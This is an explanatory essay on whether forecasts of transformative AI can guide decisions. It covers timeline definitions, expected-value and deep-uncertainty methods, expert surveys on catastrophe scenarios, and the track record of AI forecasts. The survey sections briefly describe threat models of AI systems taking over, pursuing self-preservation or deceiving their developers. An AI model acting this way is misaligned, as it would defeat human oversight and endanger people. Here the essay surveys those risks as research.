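# Can we understand where transformative AI is heading well enough to act on it?

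## What a forecast must tell you before it can guide a decision

Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation dramatically, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress. Governments, AI companies, charitable funders and individual researchers already make choices that depend on when it will arrive and what will happen when it does, such as which safety research to fund, which laws to write, and whether to spend five years building an institution. Specialists disagree about both, and their estimates of when it will arrive sometimes differ by decades. It is an open question whether anyone can understand where AI is heading well enough to choose sensibly despite that disagreement.

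Much of the evidence about transformative AI will come only with the systems themselves, when it will be too late to start many of the measures that would have helped. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the uncertainty will probably not clear until the events are under way and only blunt, hurried responses remain. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the policymaker's version of this problem an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave its people exposed to serious harm. They find it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, hold its pace, or accelerate dramatically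 if AI begins to speed up AI research.

### The main terms

Researchers define transformative AI differently. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2016, defined it as AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Ord sets the threshold at the point when AI could take over from humanity if its goals conflicted with ours, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold to help with planning, because a project that matures after it is likely to run into severe disruption.

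*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that does most or all cognitive work at least as well as people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, defines it as a system that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. The study also lists a stricter definition, which requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. A system that could replace a typical accountant, programmer and paralegal might meet the looser definition but not the stricter one. Wording can change a forecast by decades. In a single 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. In wargames that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations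 also varied dramatically with their definition of AGI and the lead time they thought they had.

A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, and it should be a probability distribution. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, has published one for AI that can match or beat the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work. As Ord described it in March 2026, the distribution peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27 percent chance that the milestone would come by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Someone who hears only "2030" will probably take it to mean within a year or so of 2030. Ord also divides the distribution by American presidential terms and gets 28 percent for the current term, 35 percent for the next, 13 percent for the one after and 24 percent for everything later. A planner who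 prepared only for the most likely term would ignore almost two thirds of the probability.

*Takeoff* is the growth of AI capabilities after they reach roughly human level. The term is used mainly to discuss the speed of that growth, which researchers also measure in different ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts the time from human-level to superintelligent AI, and calls minutes or days fast and decades or centuries slow. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one. Such a takeoff would still be extremely fast by historical standards.

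*Diffusion* is the spread of an existing AI capability through the economy and society. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. Sarma and colleagues therefore separate three stages. In the first, a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. In the second, firms put it into widely used products and workflows. In the third, it begins to measurably affect productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different stages. Decision-makers also need to watch different stages. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a security problem as soon as it exists. A labour ministry can time much of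 its response to the job losses it observes, provided it has already built its retraining and insurance schemes.

A *scenario* is a specific way the future could go, whether or not anyone thinks it likely. Defence ministries, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. A *threat model* is an account of how AI could lead to a catastrophe. For example, a small group could seize a state by using AI systems to do the work of soldiers and officials who might have refused to help. An *intervention* is anything people do to improve how AI turns out, such as passing a law, funding research, training students or changing careers.

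### Dates, paths and effects

A person might know three different things about the future of AI: when a milestone will be reached, how the world will get there, and what effect a particular action will have. These are easy to confuse, since an expert who talks confidently about dates can seem to be giving advice.

A date alone doesn't tell a decision-maker whom to persuade or which institutions will be available. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) sketches what the world might look like if AI companies fully automate their own research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 case, the developer is very likely one of today's leading American companies, most industries outside software have adopted little AI, and no binding international agreement on transformative AI exists. By 2035, China may be leading, today's leading companies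 may have lost their position, and AI at roughly the 2026 level will have had a decade to spread. These scenarios are guesses, but they show what a decision-maker would need to know besides the year.

Knowing what drives AI progress helps a government narrow down its policy options. Controlling chips, for example, has much more influence if progress comes mostly from growth in computing power than if it depends more on researchers' ideas. But a government that knew which was true would still need to predict the effects of its own policy. Ord thinks it quite possible that by 2035 American export controls on chips will have backfired by giving China both a reason and the time to build a better chip industry of its own. To choose a policy, a government needs to estimate effects like this one and compare them with the effects of the alternatives.

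Sarma and colleagues observe that a forecast of a 20 percent chance of some event tells a decision-maker little about whether a given course of action would change that chance. They recommend asking conditional questions instead, such as how the forecast would change under a different level of investment or a different diplomatic strategy. *Forecasting in Policymaking*, from fp21, a think tank that works on American foreign policy, similarly argues that every policy decision is already a prediction, since whoever makes it is betting that an intervention will lead to a better outcome than the status quo.

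A 20 percent chance is sometimes enough to act on. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year, and who carries on as if it won't because the experts also consider that outcome credible. The mayor is plainly wrong. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview, lists treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual among common mistakes. But the mayor can act on the forecast because he already knows what an eruption does to a town and that people who have left will survive it. For most AI threat models, nobody has a response whose effect is as well understood as that of evacuating a town.

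Ord's decision about whether to write another book is closer to the usual situation. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20 percent, and estimated that a book needs about five years to have a real impact. If a book that comes too late is worth nothing, the risk removes a fifth of its expected value, and he should still write it unless another project was nearly as good before accounting for that risk. The probability helps him decide because he has combined it with a lead time and a payoff. Ord also notes that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, so direct work today may be worth more than the same work in ten years, and in some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing late.

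Estimates of effects are the hardest of the three to check. Waiting will eventually show whether a forecast of a date was right, but once a government passes a law, nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

### A worked example

Suppose a foundation can pay for one of two programmes. Option A prepares for an emergency, with response plans and with safety measures that companies could use at once. Option B builds institutions slowly by training officials, founding a research field and setting up a regulator. The foundation scores how much good each option would do if timelines turn out short, and how much if they turn out long.

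| | Short timelines | Long timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Option A: emergency preparation | 10 | 3 |
| Option B: institution-building | 2 | 8 |

Let p be the chance that timelines are short, so that 1 − p is the chance that they are long. The expected value of each option is its payoff in each case multiplied by the chance of that case, added up:

- Option A: 10p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 7p
- Option B: 2p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 6p

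The two are equal when 3 + 7p = 8 − 6p, so p = 5/13, or about 38 percent. The foundation should choose emergency preparation if p is higher than that and institution-building if it is lower.

Suppose the foundation has two advisers, one who puts the chance of short timelines at 50 percent and another who puts it at 80. Their disagreement doesn't affect the decision, because emergency preparation wins on both views, by 6.5 to 5 on the first and by 8.6 to 3.2 on the second. If the second adviser's estimate were 20 percent instead, the gap would still be 30 points, but the two should recommend different programmes, because at 20 percent institution-building wins by 6.8 to 4.4. The foundation can therefore make this choice without a precise timeline, as long as it knows whether the chance of short timelines is above or below 38 percent.

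The payoffs are invented, and changing them changes the break-even point. Emergency preparation might keep more of its value if timelines are long, because the researchers it trained go on to other problems. Raising its long-timeline score from 3 to 6 to reflect this lowers the break-even point to 20 percent, and the adviser at 20 percent no longer has a reason to prefer either programme. Alternatively, money might not achieve much in a hurry. Cutting emergency preparation's short-timeline score from 10 to 5, with the other scores as they were in the table, raises the break-even point to about 63 percent, and the advisers at 50 and 80 percent, who agreed before, now disagree.

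Both adjustments reflect real arguments. Forethought points out that work aimed at short timelines builds a research community that could turn to other problems if there is more time, and that tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend usefully if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027. The note calculates the value of preventing an AI takeover as the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Its two authors estimated the second quantity separately for 2027, 2035 and 2045. One arrived at 0.21, 0.27 and 0.14, and the other at 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043, so both rank 2035 highest. Leaving aside how likely each date is, someone should concentrate on the 2027 case only if they could cut takeover risk there by at least 29 percent more than in the 2035 case on the first author's figures, or 54 percent more on the second's.

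The paper gives this arithmetic little weight, because a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the shortest timelines highest. Its advice also depends on who is acting. According to the paper, researchers who can start immediately probably do the most to prevent AI takeover by focusing on shorter timelines, while funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035. So two people who agree on every probability may still need different payoff tables.

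### When the parties cannot agree on the numbers

The foundation's advisers disagreed only about p. *Deep uncertainty* is a worse condition, which RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines as one where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, which model describes a system, what probabilities to assign to its key variables, or how to value the possible outcomes.

With AI, researchers disagree about all three. They disagree about the model, including whether automating AI research would set off runaway progress or run into limits of hardware and data. They disagree about the probabilities, as any comparison of timelines shows. They also disagree about what would count as a good outcome. Much of the gap between the two sets of Forethought figures comes from one estimate, the chance that people with good enough values end up in charge, given that the world has escaped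 takeover, extreme concentration of power and other catastrophes. For 2027, one author put that chance at 57 percent and the other at 16 percent, a difference that better data on chips or benchmarks would not resolve.

Ord responds to expert disagreement with a very broad probability distribution, which still allows the kind of calculation the foundation made. Some people instead conclude that planners should stop assigning probabilities in such cases. Climate researchers have had the same disagreement over emissions scenarios. Some refuse to attach probabilities because they say the science does not support any, and their critics reply that readers will then supply worse ones of their own. The critics' concern also applies to AI, since a minister who hears only that several timelines are plausible can pick the convenient one.

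Deep uncertainty also makes it harder to rely on the usual order of analysis, which RAND calls "predict-then-act". As RAND researcher Robert Lempert describes it, analysts ask what future conditions will be, then which near-term decision is best, and then how sensitive that decision is to the conditions. This approach is weak because the later answers depend on the first. The Channel Tunnel's planners, for example, mostly left budget airlines and ferry price cuts out of their passenger forecasts, and twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, its traffic had still not reached the level they predicted.

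*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) offers an alternative for cases where no best estimate of the future is available. Analysts start with a proposed strategy, use computers to test it against many possible futures, find the conditions under which it fails, and revise it. They aim for a strategy that does acceptably well across the range, even if it isn't the best one for any single future. The people who carry it out then monitor events and adjust. People who disagree about the future can sometimes agree on such a strategy, because none of them has to give up a forecast first.

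One weakness of preparing for a range of outcomes, watching and adapting is that it takes time. Sarma and colleagues, who favour this approach, concede that if AGI-level capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, governments may have to make their most consequential decisions before the evidence they are waiting for arrives. They therefore propose starting now on whatever takes years to build, such as technical expertise inside government and the capacity to test AI systems independently. The people watching would still need forecasts to decide which indicators to follow and to estimate how much time they are likely to have once those indicators begin to move.

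## How much AI safety researchers disagree, and which disagreements change what to do

AI safety researchers disagree about what could go wrong as well as when. The most detailed record of these disagreements is a survey that Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett ran in 2020 and published in 2021. They wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The replies predate ChatGPT, so they show what the field believed then.

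Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked each researcher to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The researcher then divided 100 percent among "other" and five named scenarios:

- A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes powerful enough to dominate the world. The survey called this the "Superintelligence" scenario, after Bostrom's book.
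- Many AI systems that seek influence become capable enough to take control between them.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as sales or approval ratings, in place of what people really want, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
- Developments in AI bring about or worsen a war between humans.
- One or more people deliberately misuse AI, outside a war of that kind.

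The median answer for each of the five named scenarios fell between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "other" was 20 percent. Although the medians for the named scenarios were similar, individual researchers often gave those scenarios very different probabilities. 77 percent of researchers gave at least one scenario 5 percent or less, and 51 percent did so for at least two. Every scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more.

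Group averages can hide this because very different sets of answers can produce the same average. If six researchers all spread their probability evenly over six options, each option averages about 17 percent. If each researcher instead puts 100 percent on a different option, the averages are still 17 percent. The mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between the answers and their mean, separates these cases. It is zero in the first case, where everyone agrees. In the second, one answer is 83 points above the average for each option and five are 17 points below it, so the deviation is (83 + 5 × 17)/6, or about 28 points. The researchers' actual answers gave deviations of 9 to 18 points, roughly a third to two-thirds of the way to complete polarisation.

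The respondents weren't sure of their own numbers either, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. "Other" had the highest median estimate of any option, and most of the scenarios people added in their comments had never been described publicly. A planner working from the five published threat models would have missed some scenarios that the experts took seriously.

The survey has several weaknesses. Its scenarios overlap, since a war could start because AI systems were pursuing badly chosen goals, and two people who expected the same events might have filed them under different headings. Its definition of an AI catastrophe was so wide that it technically included a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI would have prevented if anyone had built one. Preventing that war might require more AI development, while preventing most of the other catastrophes might require less.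 The authors agreed that they should have made the definition clearer. They also chose not to ask about interventions, so their results can't show whether people who feared different scenarios wanted different things done.

### Newer surveys

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on their views of AI risk, including P(doom), which is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The experts rated how far they agreed with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters of beliefs. The "AI as controllable tool" cluster includes the beliefs that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The "AI as uncontrollable agent" cluster includes the beliefs that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control,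 and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. People who held the tool beliefs also tended to want AGI sooner.

These clusters are looser than two opposing camps. Field counted beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, a threshold low enough that many respondents could hold views from both clusters. For example, 43 percent of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20 percent agreed with both.

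Field suspects that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. About 63 percent of respondents knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things along the way, such as their own survival. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15 percent thought we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of everyone else. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, which would produce the same pattern. Field also gave each participant one of four short texts to read, chosen at random, and their opinions barely changed. Only about 9 percent of respondents worked on AI safety, so the survey mostly describes machine learning researchers who don't.

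*Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society on 50 statements about what companies developing AGI should do. On average, they agreed with every statement. About 98 percent supported testing for dangerous capabilities before release, and the same share supported outside audits. But respondents could agree with every statement without giving anything up, and the ratings don't show which practices a company with limited staff should adopt first.

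A survey of 59 people before a 2026 summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked where the field should put more or less of its resources. Forty-three wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. Respondents were split over work to prevent AI systems themselves from taking over. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more of this work, while those who expected AGI later leaned clearly towards less. Critics noted that the organisers had invited people with broadly similar outlooks, and that some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget while others assumed a growing one.

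Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in the summer of 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to it, while academics more often saw major obstacles. To explain the disagreement, company researchers said that academics had not seen progress from the inside, and sceptics said that the companies have an incentive to impress investors.

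The interviewees were divided over "red lines", limits that would trigger a major response from developers or governments if an AI system crossed them. Almost all favoured some form of transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research, but only five clearly preferred this to red lines.

### How to sort a disagreement

Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to tell decision-makers whether experts disagree over facts, theoretical models or values. Ruling out disagreements over definitions first helps, because they are the easiest to resolve.

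A dispute is about definitions if it shrinks once both sides describe the same thing. For example, the *AI 2027* team expects AI to transform the world within about a decade, while *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts gradual change like that brought by electricity. In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in which the two teams define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans. They agree that AI will remain a fairly normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that the world would not be normal if companies built and deployed it within ten years. They still disagree about whether that will happen.

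If the definitions match, the next question is whether a measurement could settle the disagreement. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source programmers. The programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20 percent faster, but the tools had made them 19 percent slower. The trial settled the question for those programmers and tools, but researchers need to measure again whenever the tools improve.

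People can also agree on the facts and disagree about what they imply. The two teams in Asterisk all thought it possible that AI would match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor think you can learn little from such scores about whether AI can replace software engineers. *AI 2027* treats some of the same benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Higher scores won't resolve this disagreement, because the two sides disagree about how benchmarks relate to real work. One way to detect this kind of dispute is to ask both sides in advance what evidence would change their minds. If they can't name an observation on which their predictions differ, more data of the same kind won't settle the dispute.

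Any disagreement that remains after this may be about values. Field asked his respondents whether humanity should build AGI never, eventually, soon or as fast as possible. Two people who expect the same risks and benefits could answer differently, because one cares more about patients who might die waiting for AI-designed medicines and the other about the future generations a catastrophe would prevent from being born. Evidence can't settle this, so a government has to handle it through politics.

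Real disputes usually mix these types. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, rejects six of their claims. The claim that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible is partly about definitions. The claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that society can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without getting them to share human aims all depend on models of the economy and of research. The last two claims are that society can give "speculative" risks low priority and should not prepare for risks that aren't immediate enough. These are largely rules for making decisions. A minister who accepted them might cancel a programme that another minister with the same forecast would fund.

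After classifying a dispute, a decision-maker should check whether it affects the decision by working out the best option under each answer. If the best option is the same each time, the decision-maker can act without settling the dispute first. This was true for the foundation, because emergency preparation was the best option under both of its advisers' estimates.

### Three cruxes

A crux is a disputed question whose answer would change someone's conclusion. Sarma and colleagues identify three behind the disagreements over AGI.

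#### Capability

The capability crux is whether companies can reach AGI by scaling up deep learning (training large neural networks on large amounts of data) or need fundamentally new methods. Supporters of scaling point out that performance has improved predictably as models grew by several orders of magnitude. Sceptics argue that the models lack a proper understanding of cause and effect, and that developers may run out of good human-written text between 2026 and 2032. In Field's survey, 27 percent of experts agreed that existing methods can produce AGI.

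Whether current methods are enough to reach AGI affects which research to fund. If they are, it makes sense to concentrate on studying and controlling the kind of model that companies already sell. If AGI needs a different design, some of that work may not carry over, and funders should spread their money across more approaches.

Sarma and colleagues would look for the answer by testing whether models from training runs that cost $10 billion or more can handle unfamiliar problems, causal reasoning and long tasks with many steps. Their examples of what AI could not yet do quickly became outdated. In early 2026 they listed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, among the tests on which models remained well below experts. By September models had scored 94 percent on it, as the writer Benjamin Todd reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026).

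This is evidence against the view that such systems can only recombine what they have seen. It is weaker evidence about work where answers are harder to check, such as running a company or choosing a research programme. Scale may also explain less of the progress than either side assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. If he is right, a planner who watches only the size of training runs will miss much of that growth.

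#### Diffusion

One crux is diffusion, meaning how quickly AGI-level systems would change the economy once they existed. People who expect rapid change argue that the systems could solve the problems that normally delay adoption, and that competition would force firms to use them. Others expect regulation, legal liability, public resistance and a shortage of robots to slow adoption however capable the systems are.

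This disagreement matters most to governments planning for unemployment. If change takes decades, they can retrain workers as jobs disappear. If it takes two or three years, there may be no comparable jobs to retrain for, and governments will need ways to support people's incomes. The disagreement also matters for industrial policy. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that past technological revolutions favoured the countries that spread a new technology widely, even if others had invented it. A government that agrees with him might put less money into leading laboratories and more into helping ordinary firms adopt AI. A biosecurity agency can largely ignore this disagreement because it has to act as soon as a dangerous model exists.

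Sarma and colleagues think this crux is the hardest to resolve gradually. A study of the Danish labour market found little overall effect from AI up to early 2024. That fits both the view that AI spreads slowly and the "productivity J-curve", the theory that a major technology shows little benefit at first because firms must reorganise before they can use it well. The study also covered much weaker systems than those of late 2026, and a decisive test may not be possible until the systems in dispute exist.

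#### Takeoff

Researchers disagree about takeoff, meaning how fast AI will improve after it reaches human level on key tasks, and about whether outsiders will notice in time. Some expect steady improvement over several years, with visible warning signs. Others expect AI to automate AI research and compress years of progress into months, possibly inside a company before it releases anything. A third group expects shortages of hardware, data or ideas to hold progress back even if AI automates AI research.

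If progress is gradual or meets bottlenecks, governments can regulate products as companies release them and tighten the rules as problems appear. If progress is fast and hidden, governments need to know beforehand what is happening inside the companies. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected companies to use models that can do AI research only internally. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that AI companies publish how far they have automated their research, and that Congress give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year.

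Sarma and colleagues warn that AI doing a rising share of AI research doesn't prove that progress is speeding up, because companies may need more automation just to keep their current pace. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* says that Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to the same article. But in an interview published at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

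The Attack Surface, a newsletter on AI risk, reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". The employees are well placed to know, but their employers benefit from seeming close to a breakthrough.

New evidence may not settle this dispute, because the experts make different assumptions about how AI research works. *When AI Builds AI* reached that conclusion after a July 2025 expert workshop on automated AI research, held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Suppose that AI takes over more than 90 percent of the work and progress speeds up only a little. Someone who believes in bottlenecks will take this as confirmation. But *AI 2027* also predicts only modest acceleration while humans still do some essential part of the work, and a dramatic change once they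 don't. The two sides make clearly different predictions only about the last stage of automation, when a government would have the least time to respond.

### Does disagreement prevent useful guidance?

One argument that disagreement about threats changes what to do starts from the Clarke, Carlier and Schuett survey. If experts can't agree on which catastrophe is most likely, nobody can know which one to prevent. Some measures may also reduce one danger while increasing another. Keeping powerful models inside a few companies makes them harder for criminals to misuse, but it also gives those companies more power over everyone else. Both concerns came up in the interviews by Field and colleagues. Whether someone should support such a measure depends on their threat model.

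On other questions, people with different threat models can favour the same measure. Independent testing before release could catch a model that helps people make weapons or one that deceives its developers. In an invented example, one researcher puts 80 percent of her probability on takeover by AI systems and 20 percent on misuse, and her colleague does the reverse. Both score alignment research 9 against takeover and 1 against misuse, restricting access to models 1 and 9, and independent testing 6 against both. The first researcher values alignment research at 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4, testing at 6 and access restrictions at 2.6. Her colleague values access restrictions at 7.4, testing at 6 and alignment research at 2.6, so both rank testing second.

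Testing is therefore a good compromise, since both would much rather fund it than the other's favourite. It becomes the first choice of both only if it scores more than 7.4. But a funder who can't decide between them, and gives each threat 50 percent, should already choose testing, because it scores 6 and each specialised measure scores 5.

The two teams in Asterisk found several measures of this kind despite their opposed forecasts. They all want AI developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. They also agree that current AI should not autonomously control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. Their reasons differ. *AI 2027* forecasts that automated research will cause an explosion in capabilities, and its team wants to keep that from happening in secret. Narayanan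 and Kapoor doubt the explosion will happen, but think openness is worth having anyway.

The two teams agree less about how much each measure matters. Both support research on alignment, but Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in other ways of controlling AI, while *AI 2027* predicts that those controls will fail once systems become far more capable than people. The teams would probably divide a fixed budget differently.

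People who share a forecast can also disagree about what to do. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same predictions but weigh security against innovation differently. Even people with the same priorities may disagree about whether a policy would work. Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected AI to progress from helping with code to doing research on its own, and most considered this a serious danger, yet they disagreed about red lines. One pointed out that the more precisely a government defines a limit, the less closely it matches the danger people worry about. Another thought that checking whether companies complied would be "a nightmare". A third worried that a limit set too early would block useful work and one set too late would achieve nothing. A better forecast would help with the timing, but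 someone would have to test a verification scheme to learn whether it works.

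## How well forecasts of AI progress have done so far

Decision-makers who can't settle a dispute about the future can still check how earlier forecasts turned out. Researchers have scored AI forecasts from surveys, tournaments and public statements. Some results seem to contradict each other, usually because the forecasters were predicting different things.

### How to judge a track record

Judging a forecast starts with checking exactly what it predicts. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 edition with the prediction "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Benaich doesn't define AGI, so nobody will know how to grade the prediction a year later. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), gave the panel's members a definition: AI that outperforms top-10-percent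 experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel's median date in June 2026 was 2050.

Even a precise question is easy to misread. An early version of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported 23 percent as the experts' probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The panelists had instead estimated what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of progress. A panelist who was sure that about a quarter of the panel would choose it could have answered 23 percent without believing that rapid progress had a 23 percent chance. The institute corrected the report after readers noticed the error.

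A forecaster's success rate also depends on the scoring method. Benaich grades his own predictions, and of the ten he made a year earlier, he counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. His success rate is 20 percent if the partly correct predictions count as wrong and 70 percent if they count as correct.

Forecasts stated as probabilities are easier to grade. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over all the questions. A lower score is better.

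For example, 421 people took a survey on what AI would do in 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with the results. Participants estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for its models in several areas. The median answers were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the scores are:

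- Cybersecurity: (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16
- Autonomy: (0.65 − 1)² = 0.12
- Weapons: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49

The average score is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent every time. Three questions are too few to judge a forecaster by, and these were partly about what OpenAI would choose to admit. Nobody could score a fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category during the year.

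A score also has to be compared with a baseline. Always answering 50 percent is easy to beat. If the answer to nine in ten questions of some kind is yes, anyone who knows this can answer 90 percent each time and score 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual questions. For AI benchmarks, a fair baseline is a forecast that extends the recent trend.

Most of what researchers know about the accuracy of AI forecasts comes from forecasts made a year or two ahead, because nobody can score a ten-year forecast until ten years have passed.

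### Older predictions and surveys

Early predictions of human-level AI did badly. Sarma and colleagues describe Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's analysis of 95 predictions of when it would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from older predictions that had already failed. Forecasters also tended to predict that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they were writing in. Most of these predictions were informal and vague, so they are a poor guide to how well careful forecasters can do.

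More recent forecasts have moved earlier instead of receding. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 and compared their answers with earlier rounds. In the 2016 survey, researchers saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 38 and then to 24. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. Metaculus sets a lower bar for AGI than many definitions do.

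The survey dates also depend heavily on how the questions are worded. The same researchers put the full automation of labour 69 years later than machines that outperform people at every task, which is strange, because such machines could presumably do every job as well. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Automation may have seemed harder because respondents had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers before they answered the question about all jobs.

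Another difference in wording changed the forecasts by a factor of two. Half the respondents saw fixed years and estimated the chance that machines would outperform people by each one. The other half saw fixed probabilities and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. The chance reached 50% in 34 years when respondents were given fixed years, and in 17 years when they were given fixed probabilities. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally.

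Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that the final date also depends on choices the analysts make. Each respondent gives only three points, so analysts must choose a curve to fit to them and a way to combine everyone's curves.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' forecast for when AI would outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, but their forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and seems to have changed researchers' views of the distant future much more than their views of what AI would do next.

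Steadier forecasts were not always more accurate. The 2023 respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, and 27 years to solve long-standing open problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, a few famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In a similar survey in December 2024, the median forecast for solving such problems was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

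### Tournaments and expert panels

A forecasting tournament sets exact questions in advance and rewards accuracy, so it should produce better forecasts than a survey. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted AI scores on two tests, MATH and MMLU. Superforecasters are people with a proven record on short-term questions, mostly about world events. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), those in the contest badly underestimated progress on both tests. Forecasters underestimated progress again in Steinhardt's follow-up contest for 2023, and AI experts underestimated it by even more.

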